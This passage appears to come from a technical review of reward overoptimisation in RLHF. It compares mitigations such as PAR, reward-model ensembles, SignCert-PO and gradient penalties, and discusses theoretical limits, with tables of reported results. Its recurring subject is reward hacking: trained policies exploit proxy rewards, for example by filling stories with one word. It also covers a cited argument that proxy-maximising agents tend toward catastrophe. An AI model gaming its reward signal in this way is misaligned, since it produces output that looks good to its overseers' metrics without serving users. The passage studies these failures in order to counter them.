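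With 805 prompts, each of the higher win rates has a standard error of roughly 1.7 percentage points, so PAR's 3.8-point lead over min-max scaling suggests that PAR is better but does not establish it. The methods differed more clearly after a second epoch, when the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM fell while PAR's remained high and fairly stable. Fu and colleagues interpret this as PAR delaying overoptimisation.

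One reference response worked about as well as ten, but σ(r) with no reference did much worse. Centring without a sigmoid also did badly.

### How much the weak KL penalty explains

Fu and colleagues' untransformed baseline had a very weak KL penalty. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used KL coefficients between 0.088 and 0.29 with untransformed scores, so even their weakest penalty was about 18 times as strong. With the log-sigmoid, Wang and colleagues used weaker penalties, between 0.020 and 0.14, to reach similar KL distances. The two groups' reward models may have had different scales, but a gap this large suggests that the untransformed baseline had little chance of performing well in the main comparison.

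Min-max scaling shrinks the scores, which is equivalent to raising the KL coefficient λ as long as the range of observed scores stays fixed. If the range is 10, a coefficient of 0.005 acts like 0.05 on the original scores. Clipping has a slope of 1 for most scores, so it leaves the effective coefficient unchanged there. Min-max scaling reached 67.0% and clipping about zero, which suggests that most of the benefit in this experiment came from weakening the reward relative to the KL penalty. The sigmoid's shape accounts for at most the remaining 3.8 points after one epoch, although it mattered more in the second.

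PAR's effective penalty changes with the score. Dividing λ by the transform's slope gives the coefficient that would have the same local effect on untransformed scores. With λ at 0.005, that coefficient is 0.02 for a response that scores the same as the reference, 0.11 for one that scores 3 points higher, and 2.0 for one that scores 6 points higher. The policy can therefore change quickly at first, but the effective penalty increases as its scores rise.

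Fu and colleagues tested this alternative by training on the untransformed score with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The win rate improved and the proxy reward fell, but PAR still had a higher win rate at a similar proxy reward. They report only this one stronger setting, and a finer search might have found a better one.

PAR's upper limit on reward does not restrict the policy much when the KL penalty is so weak. The average reward can rise by at most 0.5 from its starting value, so the policy can benefit from drifting until the penalty reaches 0.5. With a coefficient of 0.005, that allows a KL distance of up to 100 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000 sampling. A coefficient of 0.1 would reduce the maximum to 5 nats.

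### How much critic instability explains

In some runs the proxy reward eventually collapsed along with quality, which points to unstable training rather than overoptimisation.

A second set of experiments helps separate the two failures. Fu and colleagues trained four base models on helpful dialogues from Anthropic's dataset, with GPT-5-nano as judge. They used PPO, A2C (advantage actor-critic) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). A2C has a critic, like PPO, but lacks some of PPO's safeguards. GRPO has no critic and compares several responses to the same prompt. The table describes the runs on untransformed scores.

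| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Gradual decline | Collapse | Mild late decline |
| Gemma2-9B | Collapse to a win rate of zero | Collapse to a win rate of zero | Mild late decline |
| Llama3.1-8B | Collapse | Stable | Decline from 68% to 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Stable | Stable | Stable |

Four of the eight runs with a critic collapsed, and none of the four GRPO runs did. PAR prevented all four collapses. With Gemma2-2B under A2C, for example, the untransformed run ended at a win rate of 40% and the PAR run at about 74%. This supports the idea that a bounded reward protects the critic, although learning rates and training lengths also differed between algorithms.

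PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate still fell as the proxy reward rose, but it ended at 62% with PAR, compared with 52% for the untransformed score. With Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not collapse under any algorithm, PAR finished slightly behind the untransformed score, at 81% against 84%. Fu and colleagues suggest that this model's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the reward's shape.

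GRPO's reward normalisation offers a further explanation for the smaller effect. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three responses score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference, PAR gives them almost equal rewards of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, but normalisation turns these into −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00. The untransformed scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, which are similar, so normalisation undoes most of the flattening. In Fu and colleagues' PPO implementation, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so its influence grows as the transformed reward flattens. This does not happen in their GRPO implementation, where the penalty is a separate term in the loss.

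An independent test also found little benefit. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used PAR as a baseline for its own method under GRPO. On Anthropic's dialogues, PAR raised an AI judge's average score from 0.835 to 0.849 with Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.867 to 0.876 with Qwen3-4B. The reward model's average scores on the test set were all below 0.09. At that scale the sigmoid is nearly linear, so unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores first, PAR and the untransformed reward should have behaved almost identically.

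On mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1, PAR lowered average accuracy from 39.8% to 39.3% with the smaller model and raised it from 54.8% to 55.0% with the larger one. A sigmoid only changes the values of the two possible rewards, and the usual GRPO normalisation removes any change in their spacing by dividing by the standard deviation. With that normalisation, these differences therefore mostly reflect variation between runs.

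Overoptimisation can occur without a critic, so stabilising the critic cannot always prevent it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy with a variant of GRPO, which has no critic, using preference reward models for clinical counselling and creative writing. In both tasks the proxy reward kept rising while scores on an external benchmark peaked and then fell. By the end of the creative-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

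### What the human evaluation adds

The PAR results depend heavily on AI judges, so two authors rated 200 comparisons between PAR policies and the reference policy. The comparisons came from all the checkpoints of the Gemma2-2B PPO run on Anthropic's data. The two raters gave the PAR policies win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano's judgements.

The AI judge, GPT-5-nano, agreed with each human rater on about 75% of examples, nearly as often as the two raters agreed with each other (78%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45 between each rater and the judge and 0.53 between the two raters.

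This supports the judge's overall win rate for PAR but not the comparison with other methods, because the raters saw no responses from policies trained on untransformed scores. Combining all the checkpoints also hides any change during training. An AI judge might well be less reliable on an overoptimised policy's strange responses, and the evaluation did not test that.

### Whether a bounded transform can raise the peak

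Fu and colleagues claim that PAR widens the window for stopping training, but not that it makes the best checkpoint much better. They add that the proxy reward levels off within this window in their experiments, so developers could use the plateau as a signal to stop and would need fewer external evaluations.

The plateau is a convenient signal, but it occurs partly because the sigmoid flattens, regardless of quality. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted win rate matched the judge's until it reached about 0.8, after which the measured win rate fell. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, where PAR's slope is 0.16, still about two-thirds of its maximum. The policy therefore still gains reward where the reward model has become unreliable.

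A limited effect on the peak is expected, because PAR preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt and so leaves best-of-n unchanged. Under a KL penalty, however, PAR can raise the peak by changing the gaps between scores. The table illustrates this with the earlier example, in which brief, detailed and rare padded answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and −2 and scores of 0, 1 and 3. It gives the average true reward of the optimal policy.

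| KL coefficient | Untransformed score | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | −1.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.075 | −2.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

PAR peaks at 0.93, compared with 0.86 for the untransformed score. The untransformed gap between padded and detailed answers is twice the gap between detailed and brief ones. PAR reduces this ratio to 1.3, so the policy can stop producing brief answers before padded ones dominate. The same compression reduces the influence of heavy-tailed errors, in which a few responses get enormously inflated scores. But padded answers still rank first, and the policy ends up writing almost nothing else when the penalty is weak enough. Best-of-10 averages 1.00 in this example with either reward. The transform therefore recovers some quality that reinforcement learning would otherwise lose, but it doesn't improve on what selecting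 answers by rank can achieve.

In practice, this recovery seems small for PAR. It could matter more where prompts differ greatly in difficulty, because a nonlinear transform also redistributes KL distance between prompts. That may explain part of the gain Wang and colleagues measured.

Corrections that change the ranking of responses can fix more kinds of error. *One Bias After Another* describes a correction that removes specific biases from a reward model after it has been trained. Baldo and colleagues instead correct the reward during policy training. Every five steps, a separate language model examines 32 of the policy's responses and may write a penalty for a recurring fault that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then checks every new response and subtracts 0.5 from its reward for each penalty that applies. The table compares this method with training on the reward model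 alone. The end score is an average over checkpoints from the last quarter of training.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, best | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval (counselling) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In both tasks, the penalties raised the best checkpoint's score as well as the final score. The average score late in training with penalties was also higher than the best single checkpoint's score without them, so a lucky choice of checkpoint is unlikely to explain the difference. However, obtaining the extra information requires a capable model to find the bad habits and a judge to check every response, whereas PAR requires only one additional score per prompt.

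## Theoretical limits on what regularisation can gain

Most regularisers add no new judgements of quality, so they can only use the existing preference pairs and what the reward model learned in pretraining. Theoretical work sets some limits on how much they can gain from these, but each limit depends on assumptions that real reward models may not satisfy.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

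Aouad and colleagues model a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses relevant. An annotator compares M pairs, without choosing them for their rewards or for any future prompt. The policy sees the comparisons and responds to a prompt while keeping its average KL distance from the reference policy within a budget K. Its average gold reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most

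σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

This holds for every method of turning comparisons into scores, so within the model no training loss or regulariser can beat it.

The proof has one argument for K and another for M. For any positive number t, the policy's average of t · (reward − μ) is at most K plus the logarithm of the reference policy's average of e^(t · (reward − μ)). For normal rewards, that logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

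The bound in terms of M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response from the comparisons or, if all of them are below average, pick another response and gain nothing on average. The best of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, so the expected gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the added 1 accounts for the option of gaining nothing.

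This data term grows very slowly. If 2p = 1, it is 4.54σ for 30,000 comparisons and 5.02σ for 300,000, so ten times as much data raises it by about 11%. Doubling it from 4.54σ would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ comparisons.

A policy can also get close to this ceiling. If the annotator compares every pair among √(2M) responses, the policy can learn their order and pick the best relevant one. For large K and M, its gain approaches the same formula with p√(2M) in place of 1 + 2pM, which puts it below the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels don't change the gain it approaches, because each response is in many comparisons and the errors average out.

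The formula's value levels off as K grows but never falls. In this model, a larger KL budget cannot hurt a policy that uses the best possible estimate of each reward. A decline therefore means the proxy estimates reward less accurately than the comparisons allow. A regulariser could prevent the decline and raise the peak, but only up to the ceiling.

### Testing the law for data

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward under best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

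With noise-free labels and the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. This is good evidence that the peak grows slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root, because a line in log M explained 99.0%. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

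In the noisy version, a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. With these noisy labels, the √(log M) fit explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, below the 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M).

The fits do not test the explanation behind the formula. Each line has a free slope and intercept, so the experiment checks the shape of the growth but not its predicted size. The test prompts and their 8,192 responses were also new. If rewards were independent, comparisons between other responses would provide no information about the new ones, and the gain would be zero. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts, but their proof requires the same responses to recur. The measured gains must therefore come from similarities between responses, which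 the model leaves out.

### How pretrained knowledge escapes the ceiling

A simple example shows how much the independence premise matters. Suppose gold reward is one visible feature, such as formality, multiplied by either σ or −σ with equal probability. The feature follows a standard normal distribution across responses. A single comparison reveals the sign, and with it the reward of every response. The policy can then gain the full σ√(2K), which is 4σ when K is 8 nats. With one comparison and 2p = 1, the formula would limit the gain to 1.18σ.

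Real rewards lie between full independence and dependence on a single feature. Much of the theory of RLHF, including *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features that all responses share. A reward model can then learn the weights from comparisons and apply them to responses that no annotator has seen.

A regulariser that preserves good pretrained features can therefore gain more from the same comparisons than the formula allows. GRM's text-generation loss is meant to do this, and it raised accuracy on unfamiliar pairs by more than a tenfold increase in data did. But nobody appears to have repeated the peak gold reward experiment with regularised reward models.

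*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a related model that measures information in bits. The designer sends a message about the true reward and the agent builds its proxy from that message, so the proxy cannot contain more information about the true reward than the message does. M yes-or-no labels carry at most M bits, and no regulariser can add to them. Pretraining helps on this account because text written by people carries further information about what people value. Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount instead gives valuable results, similar to stopping near the peak of an overoptimisation curve.

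### Rare, enormous errors

The ceiling σ√(2K) applies to normally distributed gold reward, but proxy reward may have no such limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed proxy errors, whose probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at any KL distance above zero.

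The construction makes extreme scores slightly more common. For a high threshold t, it raises the probability of scoring above t to 10/t, so the average score rises by about 10 whatever the threshold. The table gives the KL distance for two distributions of scores under the reference policy.

| Original chance of exceeding t | Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
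| e^(−√t), heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 1% | 0.26 |
| e^(−√t), heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.010 |
| e^(−t), light-tailed | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e^(−t), light-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in proxy reward requires less KL distance as the threshold rises. If gold reward is light-tailed, it can rise only slightly at a small KL distance. At 0.010 nats, for example, normally distributed gold reward can rise by at most 0.14 standard deviations. A KL penalty therefore does not rule out a policy with a very high proxy reward and almost no improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They acknowledge that such policies are not the only ones with high proxy reward, so training may not find them.

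If error and quality are instead both light-tailed and independent of each other, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit.

### What bounding the reward removes

If a transform such as PAR keeps every reward between 0 and 1, the policy's average reward can rise by at most √(K/2) at a KL distance of K, which is 0.07 at 0.010 nats. A few extreme scores can no longer produce a large average at a KL distance near zero, so this version of the argument fails.

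The limit has to apply to the reward for each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that putting the average reward through a sigmoid would not help, because a policy could get close to the limit through rare extreme scores while keeping its KL distance near zero. Bounding is also a drawback when true quality is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent's bounded reward would differ little between a large loss and a ruinous one.

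Another remedy changes the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(π/π₀)^(α − 1)]

The average is over the policy's responses. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL divergence, and larger values of α penalise big increases in probability more heavily. For the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of a million, the KL divergence is 0.010 nats and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 977. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions, but this does not ensure that gold reward improves.

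In their experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed while proxy reward generally kept rising. Rényi divergences of higher order α gave a steadier relationship between gold and proxy reward. Part of this improvement could come from a stronger penalty, because Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises and the penalty coefficient was the same throughout.

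The power transform keeps the ranking of responses but widens the gaps between high scores, whereas PAR compresses them. The collapse therefore supports the idea that PAR can soften a decline under a KL penalty. But Zhang, Li and colleagues had to create the heavy tails, since common open reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### What bounding leaves in place

Kwa and colleagues also consider a simpler form of optimisation, which keeps only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected responses returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. Bounding the reward with a sigmoid doesn't change this result, because it preserves the ranking of responses.

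Overoptimisation can also occur without heavy tails if error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses with quality between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32, because most of them are middling responses with lucky scores. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average approaches 0 at very high thresholds. It actually approaches 1, because the better of the middling responses need less luck, but it still stops far short of the scores.)

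Dependence is probably the more important problem for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored very highly. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.026.

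According to Kwa and colleagues' theorem, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on quality. They acknowledge that a better search might find more extreme scores, or that Gao and colleagues' reward models might have had heavier tails. If their explanation is right, bounded rewards protect mainly against heavy-tailed errors, which these two reward models do not show.

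### Rewards that barely separate responses

Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can train a policy badly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of training depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, including gold reward, is at least proportional to

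(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

When all the likely responses have similar scores, the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues also show that it cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. A reward model could rank every response correctly and still have large score differences only for responses the policy almost never writes.

Dividing every score by ten reduces the variance by a factor of 100, which raises this lower bound on training time by a factor of 4.6. The actual delay can be longer, and with simple gradient ascent and no KL penalty, training would take ten times as long. Developers can correct a difference in overall scale by normalising the scores. Razin and colleagues did this in their experiments, so the remaining differences in variance came from how well each reward model separated the responses.

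They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO, with ArmoRM as the gold model. Five proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward kept the gold model's ranking but compressed the gaps between scores. The table shows three of the proxies, the gold reward and the compressed gold reward.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
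|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Gold reward rose much more slowly when training on the compressed reward than on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, although these correlations come from only six reward models.

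The advantage of high variance was temporary. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. More accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. High variance alone does not guarantee a good reward model. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every initial policy, but it was inaccurate, and gold reward did not rise to match.

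A regulariser that lowers reward variance can look robust because the policy has barely moved. PAR's reward variance falls as the policy improves. Suppose the reward model's scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1. PAR's reward then has a variance of about 0.043 when the average score equals the reference response's score, but only 0.001 when the average is 4 points higher. Training may therefore slow sharply, which would look like a wide stopping window on a plot against training steps.

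Some training methods already use reward variance to choose prompts, either by sampling prompts in proportion to it or by dropping those on which the policy nearly always succeeds or fails. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies a similar principle to instruction-following tasks, where responses receive graded scores instead of a pass or fail.

### Mediocre responses that hold training back

Training can also stall when the reward separates good responses from bad ones. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, extend the work on reward variance by asking which responses gain probability during training. In their simplest setting, each response has its own adjustable logit, the number that determines its probability. That logit changes at a rate of

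π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other responses have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.014 and the mediocre one's at 0.372, about 26 times as fast. The policy moves towards the mediocre response first, and may then take a very long time to leave it, because gradients are small when one response dominates.

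If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best response's logit then grows at 0.020, while the mediocre response's slowly shrinks. The error therefore speeds up training, and Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. A transform that flattens high scores could slow training, because it reduces the advantage of excellent responses over good ones.

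They also classify errors on very unlikely responses as benign, because limited training hardly changes the probability of such responses. In their theorem, the probability below which a response's error is harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. Strong optimisation can make unlikely responses common, so the result does not rule out overoptimisation.

In practice, this makes accuracy a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and compared the gains in gold reward with several accuracy measures. One measure ignores a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, since such responses are unlikely to gain probability. It usually predicted the gains better than standard accuracy did, but no measure's correlation with the gains reached 0.4, and some correlations were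 negative. A regulariser that improves benchmark accuracy may therefore not produce a better policy.

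## Benchmarks and head-to-head comparisons

Researchers who test their own method also choose the baselines and often the baselines' settings. Tests by other groups are a useful check if they measure the quality of the trained policy. The reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is an unreliable substitute, though it is much easier to measure.

### Accuracy and the trained policy

Shang and colleagues found only weak correlations between accuracy and the gain in gold reward, possibly because the pairs in a test set differ from the responses the policy writes. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues avoided this problem in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) by measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses during training, but even this measure did not reliably predict the result.

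The SignCert-PO method leaves the reward model unchanged. Policy training normally makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. SignCert-PO shrinks this update when a small change to the reward head could move the response to the other side of the average. It reverses the update for the least certain fraction q of each batch.

The policies learned to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The table gives the reward model's average accuracy during training and the policy's final win rate against human-written summaries. Both are percentages and use an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the ground truth.

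| q | Pythia-1B, accuracy | Pythia-1B, win rate | Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method off | 52.9 | 21.0 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| 0.1 | 60.6 | 20.3 | 67.1 | 66.0 |
| 0.2 | 60.3 | 30.1 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| 0.25 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 69.2 | 64.1 |
| 0.3 | 62.1 | 49.8 | 69.3 | 63.7 |
| 0.4 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 60.1 |
| 0.5 | 64.6 | 53.4 | 71.7 | 53.6 |

The reward models were the same in every row, so accuracy varied only because the policies wrote different responses. Across the seven settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and win rate is 0.86 for Pythia-1B and −1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Pythia policy overoptimised badly without the method, so it benefited from staying where the reward model was accurate. The Qwen policy did well without the method, and a higher q mostly cancelled useful updates, which can keep the reward model accurate because the policy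 improves less.

A reward model's accuracy does give some information about how good the resulting policy will be. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran their whole pipeline three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, training a new starting policy and reward model each time. With a KL penalty, the win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. The most accurate reward model gave the best policy with all three training methods they compared, although that run also had a different starting policy. The largest difference between methods within any one run was 6 percentage points, less than half the spread between runs. If a comparison uses only one reward model per method, a difference due to chance could therefore easily look like an improvement.

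### Which methods other groups have tested

The outside tests described earlier gave mixed results for GRM and little benefit for PAR.

Three papers from 2026 propose other remedies for overoptimisation, but none compares its method with InfoRM, GRM, BSR or a centring penalty. Ono and colleagues cite InfoRM but do not run it. Ackermann and colleagues compare their method mainly with KL penalties. The third paper, on a reward model that changes during policy training, compares different ways of updating the reward model. These papers therefore cannot confirm the original results for InfoRM or BSR, but they show how much a comparison can depend on the dataset, the checkpoint and the tuning of the baseline.

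### Ensembles on new data

Ensembles have a longer record of outside testing. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty on the variance between models. The last method, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, lowers the reward for responses on which the models disagree.

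Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and instructions from AlpacaFarm. In one version, they flipped 25% of the preference labels. Their best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models and flipped labels, gold reward declined when they used the average score but not when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. All three methods combined scores from the same five models, so the accuracy of the individual models cannot explain the difference.

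At the end of optimisation, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the single models' average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels. These figures include any decline in the single models' gold reward after its peak, so they may overstate the difference in peak gold reward.

Under PPO, using the lowest score in the ensemble or penalising disagreement among its members reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it over 3,000 steps with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. Coste and colleagues report that both conservative ensembles matched or beat the single model's average final result at every KL coefficient tested.

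Ono and colleagues used an ensemble with a disagreement penalty as a baseline and got a less favourable result. They trained Pythia policies for 2,000 steps and Qwen policies for 500, using Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. The table gives final win rates against reference answers, in per cent. It also includes BSPO and AdvPO, two methods that change policy training. BSPO discourages responses that the earlier policy would hardly ever write, and AdvPO lowers the reward where a single reward model seems uncertain.

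| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia-1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia-2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
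| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble beat the single reward model on AlpacaFarm, the source of the instructions in the original experiments, but lost in all four summarisation tests. Even on AlpacaFarm, the policies trained with the ensemble ended up about as good as they started, so it prevented a decline but produced no improvement. With Pythia-1B on TL;DR, the ensemble's policy became much worse than the starting policy, and one of its summaries consisted largely of the word "help".

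The two versions of the ensemble differed. Ono and colleagues used three reward models instead of five and penalised the standard deviation of their scores instead of the variance. To limit the ensemble's total size, they also made each member smaller than the single reward model. The members' smaller size does not explain the result with Pythia-1B, because an ensemble of three full-sized models won only 5.9% of comparisons. But the strength of the disagreement penalty may matter, and Ono and colleagues list search ranges for BSPO and AdvPO but not for the penalty strength. They also wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code. A poor result for a baseline could therefore reflect its implementation or tuning as well as the method itself.

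The choice of judge seems less important here. Ono and colleagues judged the Pythia-1B summaries again using Gemma-3-27B, which is unrelated to the policies and reward models. All the win rates were lower, with SignCert-PO's falling from 60.0% to 43.7%, but the five methods stayed in the same order.

### The best checkpoint and the last one

Most of these comparisons use the last checkpoint, so their results reflect both how high performance peaked and how far it then fell. For Pythia-1B on TL;DR, Ono and colleagues also report the best win rate during training.

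| Method | Last checkpoint (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 55.8 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 62.1 |

SignCert-PO leads Dr.GRPO by 39.0 percentage points at the last checkpoint but by only 6.3 at the best one, so more than four-fifths of the final lead comes from avoiding the decline after the best checkpoint. The baselines also change order, with DPO far ahead of Dr.GRPO at the last checkpoint but behind it at the best one.

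The remaining 6.3 points appear to come from a higher peak. The best win rates had standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.7 points across three random seeds, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its final win rate. Choosing the KL coefficient by the best checkpoint's win rate instead might have given Dr.GRPO a higher peak.

SignCert-PO also needed the KL penalty. At a coefficient of 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the method. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO finished ahead of Dr.GRPO. Similarly, Coste and colleagues' ensembles worked best under PPO with a small KL penalty.

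In some comparisons, Ackermann and colleagues stop each run early based on its win rate during training, which removes much of the late decline. Their own method penalises the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy barely affect the proxy reward. The table gives win rates on AlpacaFarm for Qwen2.5 policies. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the training pairs and judged the results. Training lasted up to 1,000 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 500 for the others.

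| Training method | 0.5B (%) | 1.5B (%) | 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

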